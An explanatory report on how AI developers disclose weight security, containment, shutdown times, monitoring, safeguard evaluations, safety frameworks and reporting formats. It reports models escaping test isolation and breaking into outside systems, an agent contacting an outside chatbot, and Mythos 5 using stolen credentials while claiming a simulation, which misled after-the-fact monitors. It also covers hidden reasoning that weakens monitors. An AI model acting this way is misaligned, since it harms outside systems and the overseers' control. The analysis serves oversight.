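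A developer can't readily measure how often its weight security fails, because it sees few real attempts to steal the weights and may not notice one that succeeds. The best evidence is an account of which attackers the protections are supposed to stop, together with the results of simulated break-ins and outside security audits. If a developer names only the security standard it meets, readers may not realise that the standard has changed. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised a footnote in its safety framework to narrow the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from the attackers it covered, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The claim "meets the ASL-3 security standard" was therefore weaker after the revision, even though its wording was the same. Anthropic announced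 the revision and, when it put the standard into effect that month, said it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

### Containment during training and testing

Containment keeps a model inside a closed environment while its developer trains or tests it. It matters most before release, when the model may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out how the company's protections change between research, use by its own staff and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring in the research stage. The company restricts what a model may do, separates its work from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Once employees use the model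 for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on filters. Customers can therefore learn little about the product they use from a strong containment result in the research stage.

Useful evidence on containment includes how hard testers tried to break it, how often they succeeded, how soon the monitors noticed and how long it took to stop the model. A developer that reports only that "the model ran in a sandbox" gives none of this evidence. During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported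 that they also broke into four other services. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from the research environment.

OpenAI has also published how quickly it can stop a model. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs, and it also stops the output if Control Room itself fails. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores permissions to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

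This is a much better disclosure than "we can shut models down quickly", because it gives a number, a starting point and a scope. The starting point matters because the 35-second figure covers only the time after somebody has decided to act. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A reader who wants to know how long a runaway model could operate also needs the detection and decision times.

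Outsiders cannot time a shutdown themselves, so they would need OpenAI to report how often it has rehearsed one, whether 35 seconds was the longest delay or a typical one, and whether any attempts failed. A delay also matters more when more agents are running. OpenAI mentions a research project that used 10,000 agents, and together that many would do about 97 hours of work in 35 seconds. Stopping their output also cannot recall messages they have already sent.

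Anthropic has been fairly open about a further weakness in monitoring. Most monitors read a model's answers and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. It already runs some in production, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

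A developer gains little by exaggerating a weakness of this kind, so the statement is easier to believe than a claim of success. It also gives readers reason not to put much weight on these monitors in a safety argument. However, it doesn't include a detection rate. A monitor that catches 30% of misbehaviour and one that catches 90% could both fall short of being a primary defence, and readers outside Anthropic cannot test which figure is closer to the truth. Similarly, OpenAI states that it monitors all use of its frontier models in research, but a monitor with full coverage can still miss most misbehaviour.

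### The UK institute's five steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested several developers' safeguards. It used that experience to write *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* and a template of questions for developers to answer. The institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises the evaluation process in five steps.

1. **State the requirements.** The developer converts its rules for users into requirements for its safeguards. "Users may not use the model for malicious cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from doing so". The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it is making.
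2. **List the safeguards.** Some stop a person who already has access from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people out, and some maintain the other safeguards over time. Protection against theft of the weights is outside the template.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can come from adversarial testers, fixed sets of prompts or automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
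4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can make last month's result obsolete.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification, shares it with outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

Anthropic's May 2025 report follows almost the same order, starting with the requirement, on which much can depend. Anthropic's framework required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company wrote that it interpreted this as placing significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, so readers can see the interpretation and disagree with it.

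In the third step, developers should test safeguards both separately and together, as the Frontier Model Forum also recommends. Suppose one filter misses 5% of attacks and a second misses 10%. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.5% of attacks get past both. But if every attack that beats the first also beats the second, 5% get past both, and the second filter adds no protection. If a developer reports only the separate rates, readers can't tell whether the combined rate is closer to 0.5% or 5%.

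For the fourth step, Anthropic promised to reassess its safeguards at least once a year and to take corrective action within 30 days of a significant change. It also predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Readers could check this prediction if Anthropic published the dates on which each such jailbreak appeared and stopped working.

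The steps do not specify how low the miss rate must be. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this with a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extends the idea to before release, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

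### What a useful entry contains

A developer could report most of this information in one short entry for each safety mechanism. The last column below gives an example for Anthropic's filters, based on Anthropic's May 2025 report.

| Field | What to state | Anthropic's filters, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The harm and the kind of attacker | Weapons of mass destruction; people who need dozens of answers over weeks or months |
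| Products and users covered | Where the mechanism runs and who is exempt | Vetted customers exempt; details for partners' platforms withheld |
| Test set and size | What the testers used, and how many separate cases | 25 biology questions, disguised to make about 10,000 examples; no size given for the replayed attacks |
| Miss rate | Misses on plain and disguised requests | 0.3% on the disguised questions; 1.7% on the replayed attacks |
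| False alarms | Harmless requests blocked at the same setting | Up to 21.5% on difficult biology questions in one experiment; no figure for ordinary use |
| Effort by adversarial testers | People, hours, rewards, computing power | At least 33 hours for each of the four people who beat an earlier version; rewards of up to $26,000 |
| Known failures | What went wrong, in general terms, and whether the developer fixed it | A small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, with remedies available for all |
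| Date and version | When the test took place, and on which version | Pre-release filters, with human results from earlier versions |

For mechanisms without a miss rate, the developer can report the closest measure, such as the time to detect and stop an escaped model. It should describe known failures generally enough that attackers can't use the entry as a guide. "One jailbreak worked on most biology questions until we retrained the filter" is enough detail for most readers.

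The row on products and users is easy to neglect. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic promised to keep checking that its safeguards worked consistently across its products. It said it would consider an output filter outage that let harmful requests get answers somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available, and that it expected such outages to be rare. The gap in filtering contractors' conversations, which Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 risk report, also began in May 2025. The miss rates in the May 2025 report could not have revealed this gap, because they cover only conversations that the filters check. A dated list of every product and group of users, with the share of conversations filtered in each, might have exposed it much sooner.

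## How can a reader tell whether the safety mechanisms match the capabilities?

A filter that misses 2% of harmful requests may be strong enough for one model and far too weak for another. To judge whether it is strong enough, a reader has to consider the miss rate together with what the model can do, who might misuse it and how much risk the developer is willing to accept. A reader can do this if the model report sets out seven connected steps, from the model's capability to the decision to release it.

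The table shows the chain for an invented model that can help people break into computer networks. All the details are fictional.

| Link | What the invented report states | What readers cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | With its safety mechanisms off, the model can find and exploit common flaws in poorly maintained networks | How much harm is possible if the protections fail |
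| Threat | Criminals with little technical skill who buy an ordinary account | Whether the tests resembled the likely attacks |
| Threshold | The developer decided in advance that this level of capability calls for stronger protection | Whether the developer moved the line after seeing the results |
| Required mechanism | Filters on requests and answers, and suspension of abusive accounts | Whether the protections in place are the ones the developer promised |
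| Measured efficacy | The filters miss 2% of harmful requests | Whether the protections work |
| Residual risk | About one successful break-in every 1,000 days | How much danger remains |
| Release decision | The chief executive approved a public release and will withdraw the model if the estimate rises tenfold | Who accepted the remaining risk, and what would change their mind |

The links also have to concern the same danger. A report could have every row filled in and still be misleading if its threshold was about unskilled criminals but its filter was tested on requests that only an expert would write.

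OpenAI's internal process follows much of this chain. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two documents for each decision, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews both, assesses the residual risk and recommends whether to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If a public report included the group's recommendation and management's response, readers would see how the company used the evidence to decide on the release.

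### A worked example

The residual risk in the invented report comes from multiplying three numbers:

harmful outcomes per day = harmful requests per day × miss rate × chance that an answer leads to harm

With 50 harmful requests a day, a 2% miss rate and a 0.1% chance that an answer leads to harm, the expected number of harmful outcomes is 50 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.001 a day, or one every 1,000 days (a little under three years).

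The developer then puts a stronger model behind the same filters. Its advice is better, so the chance that an answer leads to harm rises to 5%. The miss rate is still 2%, so a report that gave only the miss rate would look as reassuring as the old one, even though the risk is 50 times higher.

| | Harmful requests a day | Miss rate | Chance that an answer leads to harm | Harmful outcomes a day | About one every |
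|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1,000 days |
| Stronger model, same filters | 50 | 2% | 5% | 0.05 | 20 days |
| Stronger model, better filters | 50 | 0.04% | 5% | 0.001 | 1,000 days |
| Stronger model, better filters, more requests | 100 | 0.04% | 5% | 0.002 | 500 days |

To offset the stronger model, the filters must miss no more than one harmful request in 2,500, instead of one in 50. To be 95% confident that the filters meet this limit, testers need a random sample of about 7,500 harmful requests with no misses, compared with about 150 for the old limit.

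The last row allows for the possibility that a more useful model attracts more criminals. The formula also counts all harmful outcomes equally. If each break-in with the stronger model did ten times as much damage, the miss rate would have to fall by another factor of ten to keep the expected damage the same.

A rate per request is also misleading because it does not distinguish 50 people who each try once from one person who tries 50 times. At a 2% miss rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 87%. If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance of getting an answer from that account falls to about 10%, but a user who can open 20 accounts is back to 100 attempts and an 87% chance.

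Better filters do not remove this problem if attackers can automate their attempts. At a miss rate of 0.04%, the chance of at least one success is about 4% in 100 attempts but about 86% in 5,000. But one answer may be of little use to someone who needs dozens for a long project, in which case the 87% figure overstates the danger. The developer should therefore report the chance that a determined person gets everything the threat requires within a stated number of attempts and accounts.

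### How safety frameworks connect thresholds to mechanisms

In its safety framework, a developer names a capability threshold and commits to the protections it will apply when a model reaches that threshold. METR compared these frameworks in December 2025, using version 2.2 of Anthropic's, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
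| Thresholds | "Capability Thresholds" | "High" and "Critical" | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Consequence of reaching one | A matching set of "Required Safeguards" for deployment and security | High: safeguards before release, and security controls during development. Critical: safeguards during development too | Mitigations, since the levels mark heightened risk of severe harm without them |
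| A threshold for biological and similar weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background | Meaningful help for novices in making known weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Help for groups with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
| Areas covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment |

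At least two of these policies have changed or were due to change. The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 uses Anthropic's newer thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is close to the lower threshold in the table, but CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts, whereas Anthropic's old upper threshold was about helping state weapons programmes. As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August that its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

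The points of comparison in the table can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare a new model with a world that had no modern AI assistants, which avoids making each release look like a small step from the last.

OpenAI requires full safeguards by release for a model at its High threshold, and during development for one at the higher Critical threshold. Astra was the first model to test this rule. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher safety and security standards for them, and restarted the largest on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may be the first public case of a leading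 developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The delay is good evidence that a threshold can affect a developer's decisions, although the break-in makes it hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the threshold alone.

These frameworks are much less clear about how good the protections must be. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Without a definition of "sufficiently", readers can check whether OpenAI has added safeguards but not whether they are enough.

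METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a cyber threshold that outsiders could test. A model reaches it when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, at no more than the cost of hiring the expert. Before developing such a model, the company must secure the weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. METR wrote this as an illustration, and warns that the example measures may not be sufficient for the risks they address. The threshold could still be in the wrong place, but it is precise enough for critics to argue for a different one.

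In its framework, which METR quotes, Microsoft argues for qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still developing. This is reasonable when a fixed test would soon be out of date, but flexibility also lets a developer interpret a borderline result in its own favour. Hashim made this complaint about OpenAI's April 2026 release in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, writing that the company was "grading its own homework", though he accepted that the safeguards might well be robust.

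### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the whole chain as an argument that critics can examine step by step. It has four parts, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024): scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For the invented model, a very short version might look like this:

- **Scope:** the public chat service, without tools that can act on outside networks.
- **Objective:** no more than one successful break-in every 1,000 days because of the model's help.
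- **Argument:** unskilled criminals need the model's help, the filters block nearly all their requests, and account suspensions stop those who keep trying.
- **Evidence:** capability tests with the protections off, filter miss rates, and an exercise in which testers try to return after suspension.

This format shows which claims the conclusion depends on. If testers can easily open new accounts, the last step of the argument fails even if the miss rate is low. In an ordinary report, the miss rate and the account policy might appear 50 pages apart, with nothing to show that one depends on the other. The format also makes the claim's limits explicit. For example, the case no longer covers the model if the developer gives it tools that can reach outside networks.

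Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes their arguments as "defensible". This requirement matters because a developer can write a persuasive argument for a decision it has already made. Critics need enough access to find the evidence the developer left out.

In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for frontier training, but acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* included safety cases in OpenAI's account of how it manages models from training to release. A model must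 now pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short.

This is a stronger commitment than publishing test results after the company has decided to release a model, because missing evidence can now delay the release. How much outsiders benefit depends on whether OpenAI publishes the cases or shows them to independent reviewers.

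### Can anyone put a number on the remaining risk?

A sceptic could object that the worked example is easy only because its numbers are invented. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to estimate the chance that an answer will lead to one, and attackers adapt to the protections they meet. If a developer claimed that its model would cause 0.001 biological attacks a day, the figure would be a guess, despite its apparent precision.

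The sceptic is right about such totals, at least for rare catastrophes. But a developer that calls the risk "low" still makes assumptions about how many people will try, how often the protections will fail and how much the answers will help. If it writes these assumptions down, readers can check the failure rate against tests, ask experts about the rest, and see which assumption matters most.

Sometimes even a very uncertain estimate is enough to answer the question. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that an answer from the stronger model in the example leads to harm range from 0.5% to 50%. With 50 requests a day and a 2% miss rate, the expected harm ranges from one harmful outcome every 200 days to one every two days. If the developer's limit is one every 1,000 days, even the lowest estimate exceeds it, so the developer does not need to wait for the experts to agree before improving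 its filters.

Comparing two models' risks also requires less knowledge than estimating either model's total risk. The 50-fold increase in the example depends only on how much more dangerous the new model's answers are than the old one's. Experts may be able to estimate that by comparing the answers, even if they have no idea how many attacks either model would cause.

METR suggests in its example framework that developers add a safety margin when the uncertainty is large. A report could state this margin, for instance by saying how close a model can come to a threshold before the company treats it as past the threshold. Readers learn less from words alone. When Anthropic changed its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August, for example, they could not tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

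### Why the match expires

Even a sound match between capabilities and protections applies only to the system the developer tested, at the time of the test. The same model can become more capable after release if the developer connects it to new tools, as OpenAI did when it ran always-on agents on Astra, or if users find better ways to prompt it. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A finding that a model is below a threshold is therefore provisional.

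Under METR's example framework, a company developing a model runs quick tests whenever effective computing power doubles, after each phase of later training, and before it gives the model new tools, opens it to new teams or uses it to run important internal operations. The company repeats the full risk assessment before release, after any material change and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable released models. A model report could list the events that trigger a new assessment, so that readers know when to stop relying on the report.

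Protections can also weaken as models improve, as monitors that read written reasoning have. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but denies having intended this. Fortune (2026) describes a design change in Astra, called recurrent depth, that leaves some reasoning steps outside natural language. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited their use of the technique and that the press coverage had caused undue alarm.

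The same change can make a safety measurement look better than it should. OpenAI's card for Astra reports how often the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI later revised that section to emphasise that it measures only reasoning that the model writes out. A later model might score lower because it thinks less about its graders, or only because it writes less of that thinking down.

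OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers show they have adequate safeguards at each new level of capability before going further, and that the first such check cover how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer must do to pass. Without those details, the proposal does not yet give readers a way to check whether safeguards match capabilities.

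### What release-day reports miss

A report published on release day mostly describes the protections customers will encounter. But some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened while developers were testing models with those protections off. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines the three incidents it reported in July and a fourth it found later. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside company, in which the models were wrongly told they had no internet access.

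In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic then reran parts of the record with altered evidence and concluded that Mythos 5 had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued its task recklessly.

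The filters designed for release would probably have prevented these incidents. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked all three that it studied in depth. Even an accurate miss rate for those filters could therefore give no information about the risk during testing, when the main barrier was isolation from the internet, which an outside company's mistake had removed. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The later analysis of the incidents gives that view some support for released products, but not for tests in which Anthropic turns the guardrails off.

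Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits also failed to reveal how severe the models' recklessness could be, though earlier system cards had described milder forms of it. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that was impossible to solve within the permitted limits and also mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how worrying the lower figure is, partly because the newer models wrote before acting that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right.

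Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the original incidents. Monitors that can block actions caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims about a simulation led them to classify it as harming nobody. This is a more direct warning about such monitors than a general statement that they are imperfect, and it came from an incident rather than a planned test of the monitor.

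Misjudging a model's capabilities can lead a developer to choose inadequate safeguards. The model that escaped in OpenAI's July incident had no monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do, Constantin reports. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors check the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. They add about 20% to the computing cost, but a reader would need a detection rate to judge how well they work.

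Some of the models involved might never have had a model report. According to 日本時事新聞, the main model in OpenAI's incident was an internal research model that the company did not plan to release. One of Anthropic's four incidents also involved an internal research model. Policies for released products may not cover such models fully. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The framework's risk process applies to externally deployed models and only in some cases to internal ones. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework is the foundation for its approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law.

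Research and internal use also carry dangers that public release does not. Besides unfinished safety training, 日本時事新聞 lists two reasons OpenAI gives for strict controls on research: researchers may combine models in larger groups than customers do, and training involves huge numbers of actions that no one reviews individually. When staff start using a model for real work, its mistakes can directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products.

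Some failures are also discovered too late to appear in a release-day report. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, during testing of an early version of Opus 4.6, but the company found it only in August. Anthropic had missed it in its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 records. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no further case as serious. It has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

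METR's example framework includes separate risk reports on internal use, which would cover models that customers never see. Such a report should state which protections were on during training, testing and staff use, and who was responsible for them. "The model ran in a test environment" is too vague, because a test environment may have internet access. In an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic explains that the testers in this case had deliberately given the model internet access.

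## Which standard formats have been proposed?

Developers spread the evidence linking a model's capabilities to its protections across release, risk and incident reports, and each developer arranges it differently. Several groups have proposed standard layouts for whole documents, unlike STREAM, which standardises how one kind of test is reported.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, designed a report with 100 set fields for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, designed the Hazard-Aware System Card, which both people and software can read. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire on how companies follow the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for advanced AI. Anthropic proposed a transparency law in July 2025.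 A year later, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, released a draft of its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026).

| | Transparency Reports | Hazard-Aware System Card | OECD questionnaire | Anthropic's proposed law | Partnership on AI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Describes** | A model and its use | A system | A company's practices | A company's safety framework and each new model | A company |
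| **Main readers** | Public, customers, researchers, governments | Business customers and their software | Public and governments | Public and governments | Investors, then civil society and others |
| **Fixed fields** | 100 | Three essential parts, plus optional ones | Set questions, answered in free text | A few required topics | None; four suggested headings |
| **Safety mechanisms** | Describe, demonstrate and evaluate them | Describe those for each hazard | Describe the company's practices | Summarise them in the system card | Explain how the company manages risk and tracks whether this works |
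| **Link to capabilities** | Separate fields for each | Links protections to hazards only | Left to the company | Left to the company's own framework | None for individual models |
| **Updates** | At regular intervals | With each version | Yearly | At release and after major revisions | With the company's other reports |
| **Use so far** | Rough versions in 2024 | Demonstration code | 20 organisations in the first round | Large developers already published similar documents | Draft for testing |

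None of the five formats would require a developer to list a capability in the same entry as the protection against it and the evidence that the protection is strong enough.

### A hundred set fields

Bommasani and colleagues took the idea from social media. Google began reporting government requests for user data and content removal in 2010, and 88 technology companies had published such reports by 2021. The better ones put the information in one place, arranged it under clear headings and explained it. But the companies chose what to include, organised it in different ways and often left out how they had calculated their figures. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want an independent party to set the fields, and every developer to use those fields and explain how it calculated each figure.

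The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report specific figures instead of choosing their own. In the first round of reports, X disclosed that it had over 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Dutch, Polish and Italian. A platform would probably not have published these figures if it had been free to choose.

The 100 fields cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. A developer that cannot or will not fill in a field keeps it in the report and, where possible, explains why it is empty. Five of the six government policies that Bommasani and colleagues examined asked developers to describe their safety mechanisms. The proposed report has separate fields for describing, demonstrating, and evaluating these mechanisms, so "we use filters" would fill only the first.

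Some of their advice on methods would turn a weak statistic into a measure of efficacy. A developer usually counts the violations of its rules that it has detected, so readers learn little about those it missed. Social media companies address this by having people review a random sample. If a service handles a million conversations and reviewers find 30 violations in a random 10,000, the service has about 3,000 violations in total. If its monitoring caught 900, it caught roughly 30%. Because 30 is a small number, the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 45%, but that range is still far more useful than the count of 900 alone.

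Developers can fill in the same field with results from different test methods. When Google reported Gemini's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, beside GPT-4's, it had given Gemini 32 worked examples and prompted it to reason step by step, while GPT-4 had received five examples and an ordinary prompt. The fields for capabilities and safety mechanisms are also separate, so a developer could fill them all by reporting a biology test and an unrelated filter for hate speech.

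*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), a project that scores developers' openness, released reports on individual developers and described them as "rudimentary forms" of this format. When Bommasani and colleagues assembled a sample report from the best existing entries, they found no entry from a major developer to copy for 18 of the 100 fields.

### The Hazard-Aware System Card, field by field

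Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat want to help businesses that buy AI systems or build on them. Much of the risk to these businesses comes from parts of the system other than the model. For example, if an assistant searches company files, the rules on who may open which file can matter more than the model.

| Field | What the developer records | What a reader still needs to know |
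|---|---|---|
| System architecture | The AI and non-AI components, and how data moves between them | How well each component resists attack |
| Model and data provenance | Exact model versions, with links to inventories of components and data | What those models can do with the protections off |
| Intent and scope | Intended users and uses, and known problems the developer will not or cannot fix | How the system behaves outside that scope |
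| Hazard log | Possible harms found through red teaming, threat modelling and ethical review | How hard the testers looked |
| Hazard probability score | The chance that a hazard occurs with a given input | How often people send such inputs, and how much damage follows |
| Embedded guardrails | The technical and policy safeguards against each hazard | How often they fail, and how often they block harmless requests |
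| Incident response and remediation | Security flaws and safety hazards fixed in this version | Whether the fixes withstand new attacks |
| Optional components | The software that runs the model, the design of any agents, the hosting platform and open-source parts | Whatever the developer chose to omit |

The scope field partly determines what counts as a hazard, because Sidhpurwala and colleagues define a hazard as unexpected behaviour outside a system's intent and scope. A developer could therefore shorten its hazard log by declaring a known problem out of scope. The probability score means little unless the developer describes the inputs. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous advice in response to one in ten trick questions but only one in 100,000 ordinary questions.

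Sidhpurwala and colleagues give an invented example of how the card would change over time. Users of a health chatbot find they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer labels the problem ASH-2025-0142, using a numbering system for AI safety hazards modelled on the one for software security flaws. The developer then makes a separate safety-check model more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions, and instructs the chatbot to refer people to a medical professional when wellness trends come up. Version 1.3 of the card records the hazard, the fix and the components it affected, so a hospital running version 1.2 can see that it needs to update.

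The hospital cannot tell how well the fix works, because the developer wrote in the entry only that it had strengthened the guardrails. Suppose the developer had also reported that, out of 200 questions of this kind, the chatbot gave dangerous answers to 46 (23%) before the change and three (1.5%) after it. The hospital could then see how much the fix helped. With a count of the harmless medical questions that the new safety check blocked, it could also judge how much the fix interfered with ordinary use.

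Since the card has a standard digital form, a customer's software could check it automatically and refuse to launch a product if the card listed no security contact or gave no mitigation status for a hazard. This is an advantage over a 200-page PDF, but a check for missing entries would pass a useless filter as long as someone had described it. If the card had to state each filter's miss rate, the customer could reject filters below a chosen standard, but would still be relying on the developer's own number.

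Developers could also generate much of the card automatically when they build a system, which would reduce the work and keep version numbers correct. Software could record the model version and test results, and a named person could explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. This would keep some of the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted from people filling in datasheets.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose letting each developer assign its own hazard numbers until a central body exists, and admit that this could produce overlapping labels and confusion. They have published a sample schema and working code, but do not name any developer that has adopted the card.

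### Formats for the whole company

Of the five formats, the OECD questionnaire has the widest documented use. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 20 organisations whose answers the OECD published in April 2025. Each organisation answered in its own words the same questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and governance. Readers can therefore compare the companies' answers, but an answer about company-wide practice will rarely show which filter protects which model. The underlying G7 code is not very specific either. Bommasani and colleagues found that it matched 12 of their 100 fields.

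Anthropic's proposed law would apply only to the largest developers. Each would publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks and, for each new model, a system card summarising the tests, results and safety mechanisms. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal. Anthropic wanted the requirements to stay flexible because testing methods change quickly, so each developer would decide how strong the protections for each capability should be. Anthropic was already doing most of what the proposal would have required, which made it practical but also convenient for the company.

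Partnership on AI's draft suggests four headings: governance; strategy; the management of impacts, risks and opportunities; and metrics and targets. Its main rule for choosing what goes under them is that companies should include only material information, meaning information whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers, because long disclosures can make important information hard to find. An investor might learn which executive is responsible for AI risk and how much revenue depends on high-risk uses, but would be unlikely to find a filter's miss rate. Partnership on AI does not intend the draft to replace model reports, which it considers a primary source for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers.

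*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more binding version for the United States, with a standing section on AI in companies' annual reports to the financial regulator and a dedicated item for reporting AI incidents. It favors reporting material impacts over "abstract capabilities". This suits shareholders, who need to know what could affect the business, but it is a poor fit for catastrophic misuse, where a capability may be the only warning before there is any impact to report.

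### Judgement calls and automated research

Even a complete report can hide the decisions behind its numbers, such as how to score refusals. The invented model that refused 60 of 100 questions about viruses scored 30% with refusals counted as failures and 75% with them excluded, but it would score 90% if the tester assumed that it could have answered every refused question correctly. OpenAI made that last assumption in testing GPT-6 Astra, according to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The assumption is cautious and OpenAI disclosed it to some extent, but it reads like a technical detail even though it reflects a judgment about whether overestimating or underestimating the model's capabilities would be worse.

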